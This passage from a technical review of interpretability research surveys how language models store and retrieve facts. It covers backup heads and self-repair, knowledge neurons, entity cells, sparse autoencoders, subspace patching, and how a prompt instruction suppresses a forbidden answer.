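Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences that mention Mary and John going to a store and then break off at "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads in the later layers copy "Mary" to the final position. The researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with averages over similar sentences about other people, which removes the information about Mary. The model's margin (the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John") fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail.

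After the three original heads were ablated, eight other heads took over the copying. Four of these backup heads had already behaved much like the original three before the ablation, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the handover on their own set of sentences in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three primary heads lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups caused the recovery, the researchers removed the primary heads again but held the backups' outputs at their original values. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the backups' gain, so other parts of the model may compensate for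 the backups in turn.

### The hydra effect in factual recall

The name "Mary" is in the prompt, so these heads have no fact to retrieve. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in factual recall. They ablated whole layers at the final position of 1,209 factual prompts in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's score when every later layer stays fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. Compensation was strongest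 when they ablated middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 to the score of "Dublin" would lower the score by only 0.6.

Later attention layers provided some of the compensation by increasing their own contributions. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

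The hydra effect can occur even if the model stores the fact only once. Two attention heads at the final position can copy "Dublin" from the same place, and the second can do so when the first is missing.

### Repair without a backup

Much of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured came from late MLP layers rather than from a backup. These layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when ablation stops an attention layer from promoting that answer. At layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation, almost all of the response came from these MLPs.

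Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score of "Dublin" and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. That offsets 70 per cent of the loss, even though no other part of the network holds a backup of "Dublin". Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this effect anti-erasure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on ordinary text. Many later layers compensated for the missing head, but this repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

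Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the compensation to a rescaling step outside the attention heads and MLPs. Before it computes the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Suppose "Dublin" has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the removal also shrinks the divisor by 2 per cent, the score becomes about 9.7, and the loss is 0.3 instead of 0.5. They estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shrank the divisor on every token in their sample, while substituting the head's output from unrelated text did so on 91 per cent.

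Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that cancellation is routine. In five of the seven open model families they studied, each of the earlier layers tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote, even without ablation. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often switched from opposing that output to reinforcing it. They caution that this switch may have a separate cause. The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

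For true backups, Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation. Many heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. If an experimenter removed that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. They point out that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in other kinds of text. The backup heads also start copying names in the sentences about Mary and John if they receive the residual stream that the primary heads normally read.

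### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, make the stronger claim that different neurons store the same fact. They start from a fact's knowledge neurons, which they find with a version of integrated gradients, and look for pairs that meet two conditions:

P(both active) − P(either one suppressed) ≤ T_low

P(both active) − P(both suppressed) > T_high

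P is the probability of the correct answer, and the two thresholds define a small drop and a large one. The researchers call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Their definition also covers larger sets, but checking every subset of n neurons takes on the order of 2ⁿ tests, so they searched only for pairs. They found pairs in two multilingual models and in the monolingual BERT and GPT-2, so the duplication does not come from storing a fact once per language.

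Two neurons can meet these conditions even if neither holds the fact. Suppose another part of the network has already raised the scores of words connected with Ireland, and each of the two neurons raises the score of every capital city. If either neuron is enough to put "Dublin" first, suppressing one will do little, but suppressing both will remove the answer.

Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to check facts. They found degenerate neurons for some of the facts in a relation, such as countries and their capitals, then measured the activity of those neurons on other facts in the same relation. If the average activity was high enough, they classed the statement as true. For English statements in multilingual BERT, this method had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed truths and false alarms, of 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the model's own judgement. But neurons found using one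 set of countries cannot succeed on another set because they store the individual capitals. More likely, they respond to whether an answer fits the relation.

The same group dropped the restriction to pairs in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They grouped knowledge neurons with strong connections to each other and kept the groups that could each support the answer alone. They then compared suppressing some of a fact's groups with suppressing all of them. These are the average falls in the answer's probability in GPT-2:

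| How the researchers grouped the neurons | Some groups suppressed | All groups suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| By strength of connection, with filtering | 9.32% | 55.60% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 34.42% | 38.86% |
| In pairs, as in 2023 | −0.8% | 0.9% |

In the first row, the probability held up while at least one group remained and fell sharply when the last one was suppressed, as we would expect if the groups can substitute for one another. But the filtering step kept only groups that supported the answer when active, which favours a small fall under partial suppression. It did not select for the large fall under full suppression, so that result is better evidence. The last row counts against the original claim, at least in GPT-2, where suppressing the pairs from the 2023 method hardly affected the answer.

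### Which layers the subject has to pass through

Studies of backup heads examine the final position, and studies of degenerate neurons depend on how researchers select the neurons. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, look for redundancy at the subject, where much of the lookup happens, according to causal tracing. They ask which layers must process the subject's vectors before the model can give the answer, and call such a set of layers an attribute-computation path.

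The first of the method's two operations, lock, copies the subject's vectors at one layer into every later layer, so that nothing after that layer can change them. If the model still gives the right answer, the subject needs no processing after that layer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the earliest such layer was 9.

The second operation, isolate, tests whether a chosen list of layers is enough. The first layer on the list receives the subject's input vectors directly, before any layer has processed them. Each further layer on the list receives the output of the one before it. The skipped layers in between receive the subject's vectors from a run on a different prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model answers "English". The model can still use the vectors at these skipped layers when it processes later words in the prompt, but they contain only information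 about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

Hochman and colleagues build the list with a greedy search, which takes the longest possible jump at each step. In the Merkel example, it first tried sending the input vectors straight to layer 5, but the model output "English". Layer 4 was the furthest jump that preserved "German". From the output of layer 4, the search could then jump to layer 8, skipping layers 5, 6 and 7. It stops when it reaches the layer found with lock, or earlier if the subject's vectors are already sufficient. The answer must also stay the same when the subject's vectors remain locked beyond the layer found at the start.

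The researchers call the resulting path minimal because removing any one of its layers should break it. It isn't necessarily the shortest path, and another path may work without a given layer that this one uses.

### A second path for most facts

Hochman and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 prompts in each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). All the prompts had one-token answers that the model got right. After finding the primary path, they ran the search again and allowed it to continue to the last layer, so it could find alternative paths through deeper layers.

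| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Path length counts the input vectors as a step, and layer numbers start at zero, so the length of a path that skips no layers is its last layer's number plus two. Qwen's primary paths skip two layers on average, which is why their average length and average last layer are both 7.97.

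Only 33.1 per cent of Llama's primary paths skipped any layers, compared with 78.6 per cent of Qwen's. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen much better than Llama, where a typical primary path is the first five or six layers in order.

The second search found a different path from the primary one for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a fact's primary path to the end of its alternative path. At least one of these hybrids worked for 35.4 per cent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 per cent in Qwen. Some layers in the two paths can therefore replace each other, though one layer in the primary path may correspond to several in the alternative.

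Replacing Merkel's vectors with Gates's after the last layer of the path broke the answer in more than 94 per cent of cases, so later positions do use the finished representation. But that representation was often not enough. When the researchers supplied it to all later layers and gave every earlier layer the other subject's vectors, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of primary paths and Qwen on 56.1 per cent. In these cases, later positions also needed information from earlier stages of the path. In about 15 per cent of all paths, they needed it from layer 0, where the model can hardly have retrieved the fact yet. Later positions may therefore do part of the lookup themselves, which would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that some attention heads contain links between subjects and answers.

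### From paths to storage

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across multiple layers, which must process it together. Their results show that no single layer can turn the input vectors for a typical subject into a usable answer. But a path identifies layers that must process the subject, and a layer can be necessary without storing any of the fact.

A hypothetical path for Angela Merkel might have five layers. The first two combine the tokens of the name, one neuron in the third writes "German", and the last two convert this into a form that attention heads can use. Removing any of the five layers would break the path, even though the fact is in one neuron. Hochman and colleagues' definition allows for such a path, because it includes layers that prepare the subject for retrieval or convert the result afterwards.

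The researchers looked for signs that the model first identifies the subject. They copied the subject's vector from each layer of a path into another prompt designed to make the model write the subject's full name. The model wrote the name for only 12.9 per cent of primary paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. This is some evidence against a separate stage that assembles the name, but the model might represent the subject's identity in a form that the test cannot detect.

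An alternative path would be better evidence for multiple stores if it avoided every layer that holds the fact on the primary path. Hochman and colleagues count any path that differs from the primary one, so the two can share layers. Still, the alternative paths generally use much deeper layers, which makes separate stores plausible for many facts. A fact can be stored redundantly without being distributed, for example in one neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 12. A test that treats a whole layer as one unit cannot show whether each copy occupies one neuron or thousands.

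The search also checks only whether the top answer stays the same. If skipping a layer cut the probability of "German" from 90 to 40 per cent but left it in first place, the search would count the layer as unnecessary. The paths can therefore omit layers that normally contribute to the answer, so the true process may be more distributed than the paths suggest.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on which vectors fill the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues used Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Gates's, the average last layer of Llama's alternative paths moved from 13.93 to 17.73, while their average length changed little, from 9.47 to 8.99. The primary paths barely changed. The researchers suspect that information about Gates forces the model to compute the answer sooner, and that without it, a search biased toward long jumps delays the computation.

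Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative paths may never be used in a normal run and could be remnants of training. They also note that their greedy search tries only a fraction of the possible combinations, so it gives a lower bound on the number of paths. The study is therefore good evidence that models have spare ways to process a subject, but much weaker evidence about which weights contain the fact.

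### What a small effect means

If ablating a part hardly changes the answer, that does not show that the part stores nothing. The part may be irrelevant, but it is also possible that a backup replaced it, a later layer stopped cancelling its output, or normalisation amplified what was left.

Gradients do not reliably identify backup parts. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in an intact network, so no score based only on those measurements can tell them apart. They also tested how well several methods ranked the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method based on integrated gradients scored 0.58, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

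Their own method scored 0.94. It ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. However, the experimenter must know which parts to remove first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. Finding the right starting set of neurons by brute force would take a lot of computation, since the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied has about 680 million possible pairs of neurons.

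Ablation is still informative, because repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda note that a few parts tend to matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Ablation is most likely to mislead about parts with moderate effects, and about the size of any effect. When Dai and colleagues zeroed about four knowledge neurons per fact, for example, BERT kept on average more than two thirds of the probability it had given the answer. Backups may have supplied some of that, or other neurons may have been contributing it all along. Measuring the other neurons' contributions before and after the ablation could distinguish these explanations, since only backups would contribute more afterwards.

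## Neurons, learned features and directions as units of storage

Hochman and colleagues counted layers, while Dai and colleagues counted neurons. The choice of unit can determine whether a fact appears localised or distributed. In the two-neuron network, for example, each fact involved both neurons but lay along a single direction. A fact that involves many neurons in a real model might likewise involve only a few units of another kind. Some strong evidence supports single neurons as units of storage, but most of it concerns the subject of a fact rather than the whole fact.

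### Entity cells

To find neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it, Yona and colleagues chose 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation a of every MLP neuron. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they also measured each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 generic prompts and rescaled its activation:

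z = (a − μ)/σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score for each entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across prompts about that entity. A neuron with z values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 4 and 20 has a slightly higher mean of 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 18. The highest-scoring neuron in the network is the candidate entity cell.

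In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these top cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" and "Saw". Yona and colleagues stress that the architecture does not force this pattern, but the scoring method may favour early layers. In their prompts, the word that varies ("origin" or "role") comes before the name, and attention mixes it into the name's vector over successive layers. Less of this mixing has happened in early layers, so their neurons vary less between prompts and score higher.

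A neuron can also score highly because its activations happen to be similar across prompts. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and a barely active neuron with z values of 0.500 and 0.502 would score about 250, more than twice the score of the strongly active neuron above. Among some 530,000 neurons, a few such coincidences are likely.

The score also does not compare one entity with another, so a neuron that responded to every name could rank first for all of them. However, only three pairs of entities share a top neuron: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that some neurons detect a word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, and other tests also provide evidence against simple word detection. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama"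 led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

### Forgetting and restoring an entity

To test whether the model uses these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied each cell's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3, a method they call negative ablation. When they lowered the Obama cell's factor to −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression caused this kind of selective forgetting without making the model break down.

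Negative ablation reverses a neuron's output and triples its size, so a neuron that normally adds av to the residual stream adds −3av instead. This changes the stream four times as much as setting the neuron to zero would. The reversed output could also cancel what other neurons write in the same direction. The test is therefore good evidence that recall is sensitive to the neuron, but weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary.

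The second test asked whether a cell could bring back an entity that the prompt did not name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then changed the activation of one cell to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the cell's average activation across entities, v its activation for the missing entity, and α the strength of the injection. The model passed if a correct answer's first token was among its five most likely next tokens.

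With the real name in the question, the model correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. The researchers ran the injection test on those 109. Injecting the right cell restored the answer for 63.3 per cent of them, compared with 1.8 per cent each for the average vector alone and another entity's cell. Using five cells instead of one increased the number of entities for which injection worked only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

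The researchers picked the best of nine strengths, from 1 to 200, for each entity, which makes the result look better than a fixed strength would. Even so, nine independent attempts with a 1.8 per cent chance each would produce at least one success only about 15 per cent of the time, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The high strengths are a greater concern. At a strength of 200, the neuron's activation is 200 times as far from average as the real name would make it, and the model may respond to such a value in ways it never does in ordinary use.

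### How general entity cells are

The same procedure gave weaker results in most other models. In this table, an injection counts as successful if it gives the answer at least 30 per cent of the probability it has when the name is present, and clearly works better than both no injection and injecting the wrong cell.

| Model | Cells that passed the forgetting test, out of 200 | Successful injections among these |
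|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

OLMo has far fewer usable cells than Qwen2.5-7B, but injection works about as often with them. Its cells are less selective, because suppressing one also lowered the score of the control entity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the forgetting test. This shows that the cells survive further training, but it is hardly an independent replication. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top cells were again in early layers, but only 42 entities both passed the forgetting test and had a question that the model could answer.

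All 200 entities tested are famous. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, so if the model can recognise more entities than that, they cannot each have a dedicated neuron in those layers. Less well-known entities may share neurons or depend on combinations of them. A neuron that looks specific to Obama may also respond to many obscure people outside the test set.

### Entity cells and multi-layer paths

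An entity cell identifies the subject of a fact. The Obama cell responds the same way whether the prompt asks about a spouse or a birthplace, so it cannot determine the answer by itself. Yona and colleagues suggest that such cells give access to facts that the model stores in a more distributed form. One neuron could then signal "Obama" while many later layers compute his attributes.

Several findings fit this account. Most entity cells are in layers 0 to 5, while the attribute-computation paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Qwen3 8B end around layer 8 on average, so the model could do more processing after the cell fires. A single cell can restore answers about different relations. Path length can also depend on the relation. In some cases, the model retrieved a continent in fewer layers than the location of a headquarters, as we would expect if it did more work after identifying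 the subject. But the order of the relations differed between models, so this last piece of evidence is weak.

Another finding fits less well with the idea that the model first identifies the subject and then looks up its attributes. If the model worked this way, Hochman and colleagues should have been able to recover the subject's name along most paths, but they rarely could.

The alternative paths, which skip many early layers, are a bigger problem for the idea that all access goes through one neuron. If the skipped layers include the one with the entity cell, the model can evidently produce the answer without that cell. Negative ablation could still cause forgetting in such a model, because the reversed signal might also interfere with the alternative path.

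We cannot combine the two sets of results directly because Hochman and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where the causal evidence for entity cells is much weaker than in Qwen2.5-7B. A model with strong entity cells might have fewer alternative paths, or Qwen2.5-7B might have just as many that the forgetting test does not reveal.

### Learned features

Even if one neuron can represent Obama, his attributes may be hard to find in individual neurons. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, and would also mean that the right units of storage are directions that span multiple neurons.

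A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts an activation vector h into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training pushes h′ close to h while keeping few features active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. In the two-neuron network, a successful autoencoder would learn one feature for (1, 1) and another for (1, −1), so each fact would have its own feature.

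Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tested whether learned features are better units for facts than neurons. They used ready-made autoencoders for two open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and facts from the ParaRel dataset. For each fact, they selected the most active features, set them to zero, rebuilt the activation vector and put it back into the model. For comparison, they zeroed knowledge neurons directly. Their interpretability score measures how well another language model can predict when a unit will be active. These are their approximate results for features of the residual stream just after the MLP:

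| Measure | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability, all selected units zeroed | 85% | 45% |
| Fall in the answer's probability, one unit zeroed | 60% | 20% |
| Average interpretability score | 0.6 | 0.15 |

This comparison favours features because the residual stream contains everything that attention and earlier layers have written, while a neuron accounts for only a small part of one MLP's output. Comparing neurons with features of the MLP activations is fairer. Those features had somewhat less effect than residual-stream features but considerably more than neurons. They also did better than directions found by principal and independent component analysis.

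Chen and colleagues then tested whether features separate facts more cleanly than neurons do. They took the features and neurons associated with five relations, such as a person's employer and a country's official language, and ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share from those relations from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The features were nearly inactive at 0 per cent and became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even at 0 per cent, and their activity changed little, especially between 60 and 100 per cent.

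This is evidence that learned features separate groups of relations, but not that they separate individual facts. A feature for "official language" would pass the test without distinguishing Ireland from France. The autoencoder also sets weak features to exactly zero, which helps make them inactive on unrelated facts, but the researchers applied no such cut-off to the neurons' activations in this test.

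### What an autoencoder leaves out

Features exist only in the autoencoder, so removing one usually means replacing the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction. In a 2024 post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated how much this damages a language model. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Inserting autoencoders at several layers could make them worse. In a reply, Neel Nanda broadly agreed but thought it was hard to reliably convert such damage into an equivalent loss of computing power.

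Some of the 85 per cent fall in Chen and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the missing features. Suppose "Dublin" has a probability of 80 per cent in the original model, 50 per cent after a reconstruction with every feature intact, and 20 per cent after one with a feature removed. The answer's probability has fallen by 75 per cent from the original model, but removing the feature lowered it by only 60 per cent from the intact reconstruction. Zeroing a neuron involves no reconstruction, so it does not cause this extra loss.

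Choosing the features is a separate problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a feature's mean activation can be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. The estimated effect also includes the covariance between the feature's activation and the gradient of the answer's score, which can be positive or negative. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one prompt, where the gradient is −0.1, and 0 on another, where the gradient is 0.3. Multiplying the two averages gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the feature seems to support the answer. Multiplying within each prompt and then averaging gives −0.1, because the feature is active only on the prompt where it lowers the answer's score. The study tested scores of this kind on eleven tasks, including country capitals and birthplaces.

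Some learned features closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The study calls a feature a "neuron feature" if the vector it uses to detect its input and the vector it writes to the output both closely match those of a single neuron. These features accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers and for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. The transcoders were better at picking out fine-grained concepts and reconstructing the MLP's output, but the model's own neurons, with the less important ones pruned, were a more faithful replacement for the MLP.

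### The renewed case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Later that year, in October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. About 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

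Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

These figures measure how many functions each neuron has, but the dispute about facts is over how many neurons a model uses to store each one. Every neuron could have one clear function, and the model could still combine hundreds of them to answer "Dublin". Even so, the figures contrast sharply with older work by Balogh, who described all the neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, except 27 routing neurons, as entangled, with knowledge distributed among them. The models and methods are very different, so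 the two results need not conflict.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

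The small rise in loss does not show that facts depend on few neurons, because most tokens in ordinary text do not require a rare fact, and a model could lose many such facts with little effect on its average loss. A small percentage of neurons can also be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons do everything required to predict the next token, so the figures do not measure how many of them contribute to a particular fact.

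The most relevant evidence on facts comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They describe facts as "distributed" but "still readable", because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

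In one example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron has one clear effect but contributes to the recall of two unrelated facts. Many facts could share such components, with the combination determining the answer.

This can reconcile readable neurons with distributed facts, but it also shows that the dispute depends heavily on definitions. A code made of many readable neurons is localist by Roy's definition but distributed if we count the neurons involved. Shone and Dunlap's result supports the distributed reading in the second sense, and it is evidence against the idea that a fact's neurons are an arbitrary mixture.

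### Learned subspaces

Sparse autoencoders learn features that researchers haven't specified in advance. Researchers can also start with a variable, such as which country a prompt is about, and search for the directions that carry it. In distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced in 2023, researchers train a rotation of the activation space. They rotate the activations from two prompts, swap a few coordinates between them, and rotate back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the output as it would if those coordinates carried the variable. The directions these coordinates represent span a subspace.

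Such a subspace can be small even when it involves almost every neuron. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it decided whether a price fell between two limits. Two yes-or-no variables, both spread across neurons, explained much of its behaviour. But the task uses numbers given in the prompt, so the result is not evidence about how a model stores facts in its weights.

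A successful swap may also be misleading. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. This can happen when the patched direction combines a component that carries information but does not affect the output with one that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

Suppose the activations of two neurons are (1, 0) for Ireland and (−1, 0) for France. The first neuron distinguishes the countries, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second neuron, and would answer "Paris" if it were negative, but it is zero for both countries. The model gets its answers from somewhere else entirely. An experimenter runs the Irish prompt and copies in activations from the French one:

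| What the experimenter copies | Resulting activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | Dublin |
| First neuron | (−1, 0) | Dublin |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | Dublin |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | Dublin |
| Only the part along the direction (1, 1) | (0, −1) | Paris |

Along (1, 1), the Irish activations have a component of (½, ½) and the French ones a component of (−½, −½). Replacing the Irish component with the French one subtracts 1 from both neurons. The answer changes because this gives the second neuron a value that it never has for either country. Copying the values of both neurons copies everything the direction could carry, yet it has no effect on the answer. The last row alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model stores the capital along (1, 1).

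A method that searches for whichever direction changes the answer is especially likely to find cases like this. In a case study using a related search, Yona and colleagues optimised a vector to add at Obama's name so that four prompts about his spouse would produce a chosen name, with a penalty for changing the answers to six other prompts about him. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a vector has 3,584 adjustable numbers, and the search had only ten prompts to satisfy. Finding one shows that adding a vector at that site can change the answer about the spouse while protecting a few other facts, but not that the model normally uses that direction to represent who Obama's spouse is.

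## What happens inside a model told not to say the answer

In the experiments so far, researchers suppressed answers by changing activations or weights. An instruction in the prompt can also suppress an answer. A chat model told not to say "Dublin" will often complete "The capital of Ireland is" with another word, even though its weights are unchanged. The model still has the fact, since it answers correctly again once the instruction is removed. While the instruction is present, the model may never retrieve "Dublin", or it may retrieve it and then lower its score before the output.

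A filter on a language model's output can hide an answer while leaving every activation in the network unchanged for the same preceding text. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had language models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a target word without using five related ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, kept to the rules in 34.0 per cent of its descriptions when the prompt did not list the forbidden words, and in 91.2 per cent when it did. Blocking those words at the output, by setting their scores to minus infinity, raised the figure to 98.5 per cent. An instruction, unlike a filter, has to work through the network, so researchers can trace its effects there.

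### The forbidden-fact task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, traced how the chat versions of Llama-2, an open model that comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, process such an instruction. They prompt the model to answer truthfully with a single word but never to say one forbidden word, then give it the start of a factual statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In a competing prompt, the forbidden word is the correct answer, "California". In a non-competing prompt, it is either a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Florida", or an unrelated word, such as "floor". Both kinds of prompt forbid a word, so comparing them isolates the effect of forbidding the right answer.

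The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds on average by more than 1,000-fold in the 7B model, about 18,000-fold in the 13B model and about 6,000-fold in the 70B model. A 1,000-fold cut would lower an answer's probability from 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, to 1.9 per cent.

Wang and colleagues calculated these averages using only facts for which the model gave the correct answer a probability above 50 per cent on the non-competing prompts, and for which forbidding that answer cut its odds at least 100-fold. This selection makes sense for studying how suppression works, but it excludes cases where the instruction failed.

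### Dividing the effect among 1,057 components

The residual stream at the last token is a sum, so Wang and colleagues could split it into each component's contribution. The 7B model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP. Together with the initial token vector, that makes 1,024 + 32 + 1 = 1,057 components.

To measure one component's importance, they took a non-competing run and replaced only that component's output with its output from the matching competing run. If rᵢ is the output of component i, the formula is

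importance of i = average of [LO(rᵢ(competing) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(non-competing)) − LO(Σⱼ rⱼ(non-competing))]

Here LO is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability the model computes for that answer from the sum. The more negative the result, the more the component suppresses the answer. The method is called first-order patching because every other component keeps its old output, even if it would normally react to the change.

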